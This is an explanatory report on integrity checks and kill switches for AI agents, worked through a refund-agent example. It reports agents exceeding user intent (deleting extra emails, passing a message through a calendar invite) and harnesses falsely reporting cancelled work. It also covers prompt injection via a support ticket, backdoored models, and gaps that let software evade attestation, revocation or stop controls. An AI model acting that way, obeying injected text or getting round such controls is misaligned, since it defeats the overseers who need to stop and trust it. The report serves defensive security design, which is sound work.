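# SDK integrity checks and kill switches for AI agents

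## The parts of an AI agent and the points at which it can be checked or stopped

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person. Agents write code, manage files and deal with customers. Developers usually build agents with a software development kit (SDK), a library that connects a model to tools, or with a framework, which is an SDK that also manages the agent's steps, pauses, approvals and cancellations.

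Two kinds of safeguard matter once an agent can change things in the world. An integrity check tests whether software or configuration is what its owner approved. A kill switch is any control meant to stop an agent quickly, whatever part of the system it acts on. Kill switches existed before AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous, and recent proposals by US policymakers to require something similar for AI. An agent can pass its integrity check and then do harm, and work it handed elsewhere may continue after someone uses the kill switch. An assessment of either safeguard should therefore establish what can still act afterwards.

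### One refund, step by step

For example, an agent might read a shop's support tickets and issue refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The harness is the running program that passes the model's chosen actions to tools and returns the results. It puts the ticket, the order record and a list of tools into the model's input. The model then outputs a short piece of structured text requesting a call to the refund tool to refund $40 of this payment.

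The model has only requested the refund, so no money has moved yet. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, makes the same point about email. A model asked to send a message only produces a request, and sending it depends on the program that holds the account. In the shop's case that program is the harness, which may ask a human to approve the refund, reject the call as malformed, or run it at once. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also counts the configuration as part of the harness, along with the components that keep the agent's state and resume its work. The boundary between model and harness is blurry, though, because developers train some models further with a particular harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends that any specification of a harness also record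 the model version and its settings. The same blurry boundary makes it hard to decide what an integrity check should cover.

The harness must present a credential to use the shop's payment account. Here the credential is an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that the holder may do certain things. The token lifetime is how long services accept the token if nobody intervenes, and revocation is its withdrawal before then. Revocation takes effect immediately if the service checks with the issuer every time the token is used. A service that validates tokens offline cannot detect that a token has been revoked, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation in that case extremely hard or even impossible. One remedy it offers is to let tokens expire after about five minutes and make agents renew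 them.

The call next reaches a tool gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one that, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, intercepts all agent traffic and tests each request against the customer's rules before the tool runs. One of AWS's sample rules allows a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds only under $500. The $40 refund would pass, but because the rule is applied to each call separately, a thousand refunds of $499 would pass too.

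Finally, the payment service commits the refund, which turns the request into an effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a sent email or a deleted record. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the commit boundary as the last point where the system can withhold an effect. Permission can end between an early check and that boundary. Santos-Grueiro had coding agents prepare software for release, then withdrew approval before they published it. The publishing service published all twelve releases whose approval had been withdrawn when it checked only whether the files had changed, but none when it rechecked approval in the same operation that published them.

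### Who controls which part

Several organisations have a hand in that single refund.

| Part | Role in the refund | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes the refund | Model provider |
| SDK or framework | Supplies the code for the loop, approvals and cancellation | SDK maintainer |
| Harness | Runs the loop and sends the call | Deploying company |
| Access token | Authorises the call | Deploying company, through the service that issues its tokens |
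| Tool gateway | Allows or refuses the call | Deploying company, sometimes on a cloud provider's service |
| Payment service | Commits the refund | Payment company |
| Servers | Run the harness and the gateway | Deploying company or cloud provider |

Sometimes the model provider also runs the harness. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a product in which the provider runs the harness separately from the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the agent's code executes) and prevents the sandbox from accessing the customer's credentials. A customer using this product could not stop the harness by switching off its own machines.

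Ji and colleagues call the party with technical control over a given kill switch the "intervention owner", and point out that it need not be the developer or owner of the technology. According to Perez, the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it. This division of control matters more than the exact number of points where someone could halt a running agent. Perez counts six, down to the processors and the power supply, while *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) arrives at seven by following the agent's loop instead of the equipment.

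The list grows when the agent delegates, which means handing some of its authority to another agent or process. The refund agent might, for example, ask a second agent to look up the courier's delivery record. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that each hand-over can only narrow the authority and that the owner can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a parent agent can give a child only a reduced part of the authority it holds, and being able to exchange messages gives an agent no authority. The second agent could then report that the kettle never arrived but could not issue the refund itself. To stop everything, the shop would still have to find both running processes.

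### Three faults

If the agent starts sending out money it should not, one possible cause is that an attacker has altered the SDK, a tool or the configuration. Such a change can expose everything the agent holds. *MalTool* (2026) explains that developers commonly keep an agent's credentials in an ordinary local file, and that a malicious tool inherits the agent's access to the file system. An altered refund tool could therefore copy the shop's access token to an outside server. The thief could then use the token without the agent, so shutting the agent down would not stop them.

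Hostile input can also mislead the model even when the software is exactly as its maintainer published it. In this attack, called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the agent has to read. For example, an attacker might write in a ticket, below the complaint about the kettle, that the shop's policy has changed and every order on the account now qualifies for a refund. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) concedes that an agent cannot reliably tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden in it. The refund agent is particularly vulnerable because any customer can write text that goes straight into the model's input.

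The model can also misbehave without an attacker. In one example from Anthropic, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. In another, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Both agents stayed within their permissions and pursued their tasks. A refund agent could go wrong in the same way by treating every mildly annoyed customer as entitled to a refund.

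The three faults can overlap. A compromised tool both executes code and feeds text into the model's input, so altered software can be the source of hostile input. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also groups the faults slightly differently, with a separate category for models that contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours added deliberately. If an attacker replaces the shop's model with a backdoored one, the fault is altered software. But comparing the shop's model with the one the provider shipped can't reveal a backdoor added during training, because the two are identical.

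An integrity check can only make comparisons, and its basic tool is the hash, a short value computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so if the SDK's current hash matches that of the approved copy, the two files are almost certainly the same. The publisher can also use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. Two other kinds of check extend the comparison to provenance (a signed record of the source and build process that produced a package) and remote attestation (signed evidence about what a machine is running, which a separate verifier judges).

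An integrity check does not protect against a deceptive ticket or a model's bad judgement, because every file still matches in both cases. It can also miss some altered software. Anthropic observes that users can pin a locally installed tool to a version they have inspected, but the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

A kill switch may therefore be necessary for all three faults, including altered software, because an attacker can alter the software after a check has run, and the agent may act for hours before the next check. But if the switch works by calling a cancel function in the SDK, that function may do nothing once an attacker has rewritten the SDK.

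### Cooperative and enforced stops

A cooperative stop is a request to stop that works only if the agent complies. Examples include typing "issue no more refunds" into the agent's conversation and asking another company's agent to cancel a task. Cancellation requests work this way in two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) stresses that under either protocol, a reply accepting the cancellation does not prove that the underlying work has stopped.

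In an enforced stop, something outside the model halts the agent, whatever the model decides. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that checks a kill switch every time an agent asks for authorisation, so a stop takes effect on the next action rather than when a credential expires. This check adds a step to every request, so its overhead has to be low.

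Tests of a related problem, keeping agents away from tools they are not permitted to use, show how much difference enforcement makes. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites results for a filter placed between agents and MCP tools. With only a general instruction in the prompt, the rate of unauthorised calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered it to between 4% and 37%. When the filter removed the forbidden tools before the agent could discover them, the rate was zero. The zero follows almost directly from the design, so the other two ranges are the informative ones. They concern permissions rather than stop orders, but they give little reason to rely on a written instruction where money is at stake.

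A stop built into the harness works even if the model tries to continue, because the harness can block the next call, but it does not work if the harness itself has been altered. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. For the refund agent, this suggests placing the stop in the gateway, the token issuer or the payment service.

Those controls can also fail, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens when they do. A system fails closed if it refuses actions when it cannot reach the checking system, and fails open if it allows them. TechTarget, a trade publication, advises putting the agent into a locked or limited mode when it loses its connection to the kill switch. Santos-Grueiro's design likewise can abort an action when evidence is missing. If the shop's system fails closed, a network fault delays honest customers' refunds,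 but if it fails open, anyone who can cut the connection can also disable the switch.

### The five stages of stopping time

The time it takes to stop an agent has five stages. Detection lasts from the first unwanted action until a person or a monitor detects it. Decision lasts until a person or an automatic rule orders the stop. Delivery lasts until the order reaches the control that will carry it out. Enforcement lasts until that control blocks the agent's next action. Completion lasts until work already under way finishes or is cancelled.

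Detection can be slow for the refund agent because each $40 refund looks normal on its own. Limits on total spending or calls per minute, which TechTarget recommends as automatic triggers, would detect a pattern that the $500 rule misses. Such a trigger also removes most of the decision stage. Without one, people have to work through questions like those Ji and colleagues list: where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

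An order to revoke an agent's access can be delivered before it is enforced. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a study of how fast revocation takes effect, treats network delay, the interval between checks and the token lifetime as separate quantities. An order might reach the token issuer in milliseconds, but if the payment service never checks with the issuer and the token has four minutes left, enforcement takes four minutes.

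Suppose the agent sends one bad refund every ten seconds. The shop takes 30 minutes to notice and ten more to decide what to do, and delivering and enforcing the stop command take a minute each. By then the agent will have sent 252 bad refunds. Cutting delivery to one second would have prevented about six of them, while noticing in half the time would have prevented 90.

A dashboard is most likely to miss the completion stage. Zhu and Wang construct a case where the operator receives a successful cancellation reply, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker can still act on a message that the agent had already placed in a queue. In the shop, that message would be a refund, which is hard to reverse once the payment service has processed it. According to the payment company Stripe's reference for programmers, *Cancel a refund*, software can cancel only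 refunds that are still waiting for the customer to do something. For card refunds, staff may be able to cancel by hand within a "very short window", according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*. After that, the shop has to create a new charge and hope that the customer pays it.

A deployer can gain time to stop an agent by delaying the effect of its actions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the objection that shutting down a misbehaving coding agent may come too late, after its code has reached a product. It proposes holding all the agent's code until it passes review, and tracing and withdrawing earlier contributions if the problem is discovered later. The shop could similarly hold every refund for an hour before sending it to the payment service. With the numbers above, all 252 bad refunds would still have been in the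 queue when the stop took effect, and none would have been paid, provided that the stop also halted the queue.

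## How integrity checks detect tampering with agent software

Delaying refunds for an hour limits the damage after an agent has gone wrong. An integrity check can work earlier, by keeping altered software from starting. The shop with the refund agent could run a check when it downloads the SDK, when the harness starts, or whenever the harness requests a credential, and the choice determines what a pass proves.

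### Pinned hashes

An SDK usually depends on other packages, which depend on others, so one install can bring in hundreds of files written by strangers. A lockfile lists the exact version of every package and the hash of its file. A developer creates the lockfile once, ideally after reviewing the packages. At each later install, the package manager computes the hash of every file it downloads and stops if any hash differs from the one in the lockfile.

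A pass proves that the shop is installing the same files as before. A copy altered in transit or on a mirror server will fail the check. But if the original file was malicious, the lockfile pins the malicious file. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026), one developer's survey of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, notes that a lockfile guarantees a file's integrity but doesn't show who built it or from which source. The check is therefore weakest during an update, when the package manager fetches new versions and records whatever hashes they have.

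The installer must install the same files that passed the check. One small tool for verifying Python packages has a warning about this on its page at PyPI, the Python Package Index. After the tool finishes, the installer pip works out the list of packages again and may choose a slightly different set. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it gets worse once a program is running.

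### Registry and publisher signatures

A registry can sign the packages it distributes. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* tells users to install their packages and then run `npm audit signatures`, which checks npm's signature on each one. A pass proves that npm distributed this exact file. The check does not protect against someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, because npm signs that person's uploads too.

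A publisher's own signature can give better protection. If the maintainers keep the signing key away from the registry, a thief with only the account password cannot produce a valid signature. But users have to know which key belongs to which project, and maintainers have to keep the key safe for years. PyPI dropped PGP, the traditional scheme for such signatures. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that worked with PyPI on the replacement, lists easier key handling among the new system's advantages.

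A valid signature can also belong to the wrong package. Suppose the shop keeps an internal package called "refund-tools" and a stranger publishes one with the same name on a public registry. An installer that checks the public registry first will fetch the stranger's package, which carries the stranger's valid signature. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) compares several ecosystems and finds that most signing schemes identify the publisher but not the registry that distributed the file. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, adds a second signature that identifies the registry, but its installer does not require it by default.

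### Build provenance

Many projects build their releases with an automated service such as GitHub Actions, which fetches the source code, runs the project's build instructions and uploads the result. Provenance is a signed record of that process, and a common format for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a SLSA record lists the repository and exact version of the source code, details of the workflow that ran, how it built the package, and the date the record entered a public log.

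Most of these records rely on Sigstore, a signing service that spares maintainers from guarding a key. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* sets out how it works:

1. The build service issues the running workflow a token that identifies it, for instance as the release workflow of a certain GitHub repository.
2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity.
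3. The workflow signs the record with the private key and can then throw that key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log called Rekor, where a project can look for signatures it did not make.

To verify the package, a user computes its hash, compares it with the hash in the record, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. The user must also check that the identity in the certificate matches the repository the package should come from. A lockfile can supply the expected identity. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that Python's new lockfile format, pylock.toml, records each file's publisher alongside its hash. A reviewer can then see when a file's publisher changes or disappears in an update.

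Passing a provenance check proves that a particular workflow built the file and that nobody has changed it since. PyPI warns that users must still judge whether the workflow's owner is trustworthy and whether someone added malicious code before or during the build. Trusted publishing, a related feature, lets a registered workflow upload releases without a maintainer's password. Woodruff, who helped build it, calls it "just a form of authentication" in *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing*. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews npm malware advisories since April 2023 and counts 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. These versions would have passed a provenance check.

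Provenance is more useful against a thief who has only a maintainer's account, because the thief's upload skips the build workflow and may lack the record that earlier releases carried. Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has had an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than any earlier one. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials, comprising 41 malicious releases, and the rule flagged 17 of them. It could not flag the others because the packages had never carried provenance or comparable evidence. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 through by adding evidence of their own, since the rule checks only that a record exists, not whose it is.

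Comparing identities as well is difficult because certificates often name the branch or version tag in the source repository, so a legitimate project's identity can change with each release. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, a rule requiring the full identity to stay the same raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages with at least two such signatures. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%, but then a project can no longer reserve certain branches for certain releases.

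Even pnpm's simpler rule blocks legitimate software. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages from installing at their latest version, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Refusing any release less than a day old worked better against the reconstructed attacks. It would have blocked 36 of the 41, because most malicious releases disappeared from the registry within hours. Although this delay is not an integrity check, it would protect a team that updates its SDK automatically more than provenance would.

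### How many packages carry provenance, and who checks it

The share of packages with provenance depends on which packages are counted. In September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found it on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but only counted packages with at least four releases since April 2024. The developer who looked at the 50 most-downloaded npm packages in April 2026 found provenance on only six. The gap probably comes from small, finished libraries that are widely used but rarely updated, most of which Santos-Grueiro's release requirement would exclude. An SDK under active development is likely to resemble the popular packages in Santos-Grueiro's sample, but the older packages it depends on may not.

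For Python, PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation, PyPI's term for a signed statement about a package, and that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing. Signing is much less common on other registries. When Santos-Grueiro queried them in October 2026, 5.9% of sampled releases on RubyGems and 0.1% on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, had Sigstore-type signatures.

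Few installers check any of this. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* states that neither pip nor uv verifies attestations when installing a package. A plugin system that would let pip do so had not shipped. Users can verify attestations by hand with a separate tool, following PyPI's *Consuming attestations*. On npm, the command that checks registry signatures also checks provenance, but only after installation. Ledger's *Package attestation*, guidance from a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, warns that any install scripts in the package have already run by then, so a malicious package could have already copied the shop's credentials.

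npm has since narrowed that gap. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the next major version, planned for July 2026, would stop running the install scripts of dependencies unless a project explicitly allows them. A team can then install the packages, check them, and only afterwards start the agent. The check is still a step that somebody has to remember. As for pnpm's optional rule, Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that enable it, over a third of which exempt at least some releases.

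Coding agents now install packages themselves. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested three models on installing six real research projects, some with valid signatures or provenance added and some with material signed by the wrong party. Logs of the assistants' actions showed that they opened one of these files before installing in 9 of 1,920 trials and never ran a command to verify one. Requiring approval for each command made no difference. Three frontier models did no better in a smaller test, where the most capable, at about a dollar per trial, verified nothing. Shan concludes that the harness should handle verification. The assistants were not told to verify anything, so the results are a good guide to ordinary use but don't show what a model could do if asked.

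### Why a program cannot vouch for itself

All the checks so far take place around installation. To catch later changes, the SDK can check itself. At startup or every few minutes, it hashes its own files and exits if the hashes differ from the values the publisher stored inside it. This self-check catches disk errors, half-finished updates and careless edits.

An SDK's self-check does little against an attacker who can edit the SDK, because the attacker can edit the check too. The attacker can change one line so that the check always passes, or replace the stored hashes with those of the altered files. The self-check also reads the files on disk, while the processor runs a copy in memory that can differ from them.

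Moving the check to a second program helps only if that program is sound. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites the computer scientist Ken Thompson's argument that reading a checker's source code cannot show the checker is sound if the compiler that built it was compromised. The paper is about honest mistakes, which are more common. It describes ways to forge a set of records that the author's own verifier accepted. It also notes that the in-toto format, on which SLSA provenance builds, does not require a verifier to look at every file that a signed statement covers, so a tool could report a pass after checking one file out of ten.

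A passed self-check is therefore weak evidence that the refund agent's SDK is intact whenever an attack is a real possibility. Better evidence must come from something the attacker cannot edit along with the SDK.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a trusted component of a machine measures the machine's software, and another machine evaluates the measurements. The usual reference is *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. RFC 9334 distinguishes three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. RFC 9334 gives the example of a bank's system that refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good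 state.

In the shop, the attester could be the server that runs the harness, and the relying party could be the service that issues access tokens. A typical exchange would go like this:

1. As the server starts, a security chip or a protected part of the processor records the hash of each piece of software before it runs, up to and including the harness and the SDK.
2. The verifier chooses a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
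3. The chip signs the recorded hashes together with the nonce, using a key that ordinary software cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with a list that the shop has approved.
5. The verifier sends its verdict to the token issuer, which grants or refuses a token.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could save the server's answer on Monday, alter the SDK on Tuesday and send Monday's answer again. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft standard, allows two ways to check that the correct nonce came back. The relying party can create the nonce and pass it to the verifier to check, or the verifier can include the nonce in its verdict for the relying party to check. If each relies on the other to check, replay becomes possible again.

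Passing an integrity check proves that the machine had loaded approved software by the time it took its measurements. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes how this works with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. A verifier with no physical access to the server can then obtain proof that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. This can reduce how much a shop that rents its servers has to trust the cloud provider's staff.

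Attestation can verify only what the chip measures. If the chip measures only the operating system, an altered SDK passes the check. If it measures the SDK only at startup, a program that an attacker later changes in memory also passes, because the recorded hashes stay the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that attestation has to cover what a system does while running as well as its state at startup. Researchers have also repeatedly published weaknesses in the attestation hardware, so a verifier must keep track of which chips and firmware versions are still trustworthy.

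The standards for attestation are partly finished. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies RFC 9334 to records of what agents have done. Its references show that a common format for attestation claims became a proposed standard in 2025, but two specifications for the verifier's results were still drafts in May 2026. A company can build the attestation exchange today, but one supplier's verifier may not work with another's token issuer.

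### Five changes, checked five ways

Suppose that somebody interferes with the refund agent in one of five ways, and that the shop relies on a single check each time.

| Change | Pinned hash | Registry signature | Build provenance | Self-check | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered download | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Unreliable | Detects it if the SDK is measured |
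| Malicious release from a stolen publishing account | Keeps it out until the shop updates | Misses it | Detects it if the usual record is missing or names another source | Misses it | Keeps it out until the shop approves the release |
| Malicious release from a compromised build server | Keeps it out until the shop updates | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Keeps it out until the shop approves the release |
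| File edited after launch | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Unreliable | Detects it only if the machine measures the file again |
| Hostile text in a web page | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A compromised build server is the hardest software attack to detect because the package's provenance is genuine. The expected workflow built the package from the expected source, but the server added something during the build. A second party can check for this by rebuilding the package from the same source and comparing the two files. This works only if the build produces an identical file every time, which many projects have not arranged. PyPI mentions attestations that could show whether someone tampered with a package before the build, but says they are rarer and need specialised build processes.

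Remote attestation and the lockfile both compare software with what the shop has approved, so neither can detect a malicious SDK release that the shop has approved. A shop that approves each new release without inspecting it will approve a malicious one too, and the server's signed measurements will then correctly match the approved release.

None of the five checks detects prompt injection, because hostile text changes no files. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated agents that work for different organisations. Prompt injection failed in 51% of trials with no defences and in 52% with all the blocking checks on, including checks of the agents' software.

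### Prompts, tools and model weights

Even a perfect check of the SDK would leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. An attacker could leave every line of the SDK alone and change one of these instead:

- **The system prompt**, the standing instructions that the harness places before every task. Adding "approve all refunds without asking" takes one line.
- **Tool descriptions**, the text from which the model learns what each tool does. A description could tell the model to send the customer's card details along with every call.
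- **Skills**, folders of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them.
- **Configuration files**, which can determine which tools the agent connects to and which actions need a person's approval.
- **Model weights**, the numbers that make up the trained model. A retrained copy can behave differently in the same harness.

All of these are data, so a hash works on them as well as on code. The shop can store the hash of the approved system prompt and have the gateway refuse an agent whose prompt differs. It can hash a skill folder, including the scripts, and load the folder only if the hash matches. When a person approves a tool, the harness can save a hash of the tool's name, description and list of inputs, then compare it at every new connection and ask for approval again if anything has changed. A publisher can also sign any of these files as it would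 sign a package.

Integrity checks work less well for remotely hosted tools, since their operators can change what a tool does without changing its description. Remotely hosted models have a similar problem. The shop can hash weights that it has downloaded, but a provider that hosts the model returns only answers and a model name. Unless the provider offers attestation of its own servers, the shop has to trust that the name still refers to the same weights.

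Nguyen and Husain's system is one of the few designs that attest an agent's model, tools and system prompt. An organisation writes the approved model, the list of tools and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. Each request to another organisation must carry a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiver compares the report with the token. An attacker who changed the prompt but kept the agent's key would pass an ordinary identity check but fail this one. In October 2026, Nguyen and Husain reviewed several open-source tools for governing agents and found none that let another organisation check an agent this way.

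One simulation used five language models as agents and ran each attack 75 times. The integrity check stopped every attempt to replace the model with a different one. Without the check, these attempts all succeeded because the substitute did the work. The check also raised the share of attempts stopped from 81% to 100% when attackers replaced a tool, and from 27% to 100% when they altered the system prompt. Some of the attempts made without the check failed because the model refused an obviously harmful request, but how often this happened varied greatly between models.

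These perfect scores mainly show that a comparison detects tampering when it covers the part that changed. The simulation identified tools by module and function name, so an edit inside a function that kept its name might go undetected. It ran everything in one process, without signed reports, and attested only the first agent that a request reached. In the released software, the signed report comes from the machine that hosts the calling agent. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify the report, the same weakness that self-checks have. A hardware-signed measurement of the program that writes the report would address this, but they have not built one.

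Other proposals rely on hardware. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present a valid identity credential while running a compromised model. It describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents into one protected virtual machine and combines the hashes of the relevant components into a single attested identity. The approved list then has to change whenever one of those components does, which could become a burden for a team that edits its prompts every day.

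*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system designed for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, and it looks for suspicious patterns across agents on the same cluster. In principle, this could catch a refund agent misled by a deceptive ticket, which comparing files cannot do. But somebody has to write limits that distinguish wrong refunds from right ones, and an action may already have had its effect by the time the system observes it.

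### Turning a failed check into a stop

A check that only writes a warning to a log leaves the agent running. To make a failed check stop the agent, the shop can issue credentials only to software that passes. The token issuer requires fresh attestation before it grants the refund agent a short-lived token, and again at each renewal. If someone has altered the SDK, the next measurement that covers the change will not match the expected value. The issuer then denies the agent a new token, and the agent loses access to the payment service when its current one expires. This stop is enforced because it does not depend on the model or the SDK to carry it out.

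Part of this already exists for certificates, which machines use to identify themselves to one another. A machine normally obtains one with a single request to a certificate authority. A separate specification defines how to include attestation evidence in that request. The IETF's *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024), an earlier version of the draft on freshness, covers how the machine obtains the nonce that shows the evidence is recent. The machine must request the nonce first, which adds a round trip. The delay matters little if the machine renews its certificate every few hours, but it is more noticeable if the machine needs a new credential for every refund.

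The same arrangement gives the shop a kill switch. Suppose the shop learns that version 3.2 of its SDK is malicious, even though the release has a valid signature and genuine provenance. The shop removes that version's hash from the verifier's approved list. Every server that truthfully reports version 3.2 then fails its next renewal, including servers the shop had forgotten about, so nobody has to find the running processes first.

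The condition has to cover every credential the agent could use. If an old payment key with no expiry date sits in a configuration file, an altered SDK can bypass the token issuer by using that key. A thief who copies a valid token may also be able to use it from another machine until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* addresses this theft by tying each token to the agent's private key. A service sends the agent a random string to sign and refuses the token if the signature is wrong. The agent's keys stay in a separate program, so the model never receives them as input and cannot reveal them. A valid signature proves that the right agent holds the token, but not that the agent's software is intact.

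*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a refund agent that signs every change to the refund database with a key that never leaves a hardware module. If an intruder edits a $149 refund to read $10,000, the signature no longer matches and an audit flags the change. But the agent's software requests the signatures, so an attacker who altered that software could have the module sign a $10,000 refund, and the payment would go through unless another rule stopped it. The shop running the agent could close this gap by allowing the module to sign only for software that has recently passed attestation.

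Conditional credentials can also stop an agent whose software is intact. An ordinary update changes the SDK's hash, so the shop must approve the new version before installing it, or all its agents will fail at once. As with any other stop control, the shop must also choose whether the issuer refuses credentials (fails closed) or keeps issuing them (fails open) when the verifier is down.

Refusing to renew the token does not stop everything the agent has started. The harness keeps running and can still read local files and use any service that does not require the token. Refunds that the payment service has already accepted will go through. Attackers who change only the program in memory can keep renewing the token as long as the machine measures only files at startup. To stop what is still running in these cases, the shop needs controls on the process, the network connection or the queue.

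## Ways to stop an agent and what each leaves running

The shop could stop its refund agent by pressing a Stop button in the harness or, at the extreme, by having someone cut the power to a data centre. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort such options into intervention levels, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has narrow and broad options. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or shut down entirely.

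The right way to stop an agent depends on the incident. If someone is misusing a commercial model, Ji and colleagues suggest that blocking the person's address or access to the model could be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures, which take more coordination and disrupt more unrelated activity.

The seven stops below are listed from narrow to broad, but only roughly, because revoking a token that forty agents share disrupts more than switching off one agent's server.

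| Stop | Who usually controls it | What it halts | What can survive it | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the harness loop | User or deploying company | The agent's next step | A tool already running, sub-agents, queued jobs | Little beyond the current task |
| Kill the process or container | Whoever hosts the harness | The harness and the programs inside the same container | Requests already sent, work on other machines | Unsaved work, other agents in the container |
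| Refuse calls at the tool gateway | Deploying company | New calls through the gateway | Calls already let through, tools that bypass the gateway | Other agents under the same rule |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issues them | New requests that need them | Credentials derived from them, operations already accepted | Anyone sharing the credential |
| Cut the network | Deploying company, cloud or internet provider | Traffic to and from the machine | Local programs, jobs already handed to other services | Everything else on the connection |
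| Withdraw model access | Model provider | New decisions by that model | Tools, scripts, agents that switch to another model | Other users of the account or model |
| Switch off machines | Data-centre operator, cloud provider or electricity company | Everything on those machines | Jobs and copies elsewhere | Everyone else who uses the machines |

### Stopping the agent's own software

Pressing Ctrl-C or a Stop button signals the harness to leave its loop. The harness should then start no more tools and send no more requests to the model, but a tool already running is often a separate program that may keep going. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test in which a harness was interrupted during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*,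 also found effects that occurred after widely used frameworks had reported a cancellation.

A false report like this can cause a second error. If the shop resumes the refund agent, the model will read that the refund was aborted and may issue it again. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore says that a proper stop includes telling the model only the truth, withdrawing open approval requests and stopping any helper agents. It also describes a stop that closed an approval request and sent the model the message "denied, do not retry", as though a person had rejected the action.

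Killing the process works even if the harness doesn't respond to the Stop button, because the operating system ends the program from outside. Tools the harness started may keep running unless the operator kills the whole process group, a set of programs the operating system can signal together. If the agent runs in a container, which isolates a program and its files from the rest of the machine, stopping the container ends everything inside it.

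Many companies run containers under a supervisor that restarts any that exit. After killing an agent's container, the operator also has to change the supervisor's instructions, or a new copy of the agent may start seconds later and pick up the next ticket. The payment service may still carry out a request the agent sent just before the kill.

### Refusing the agent's requests

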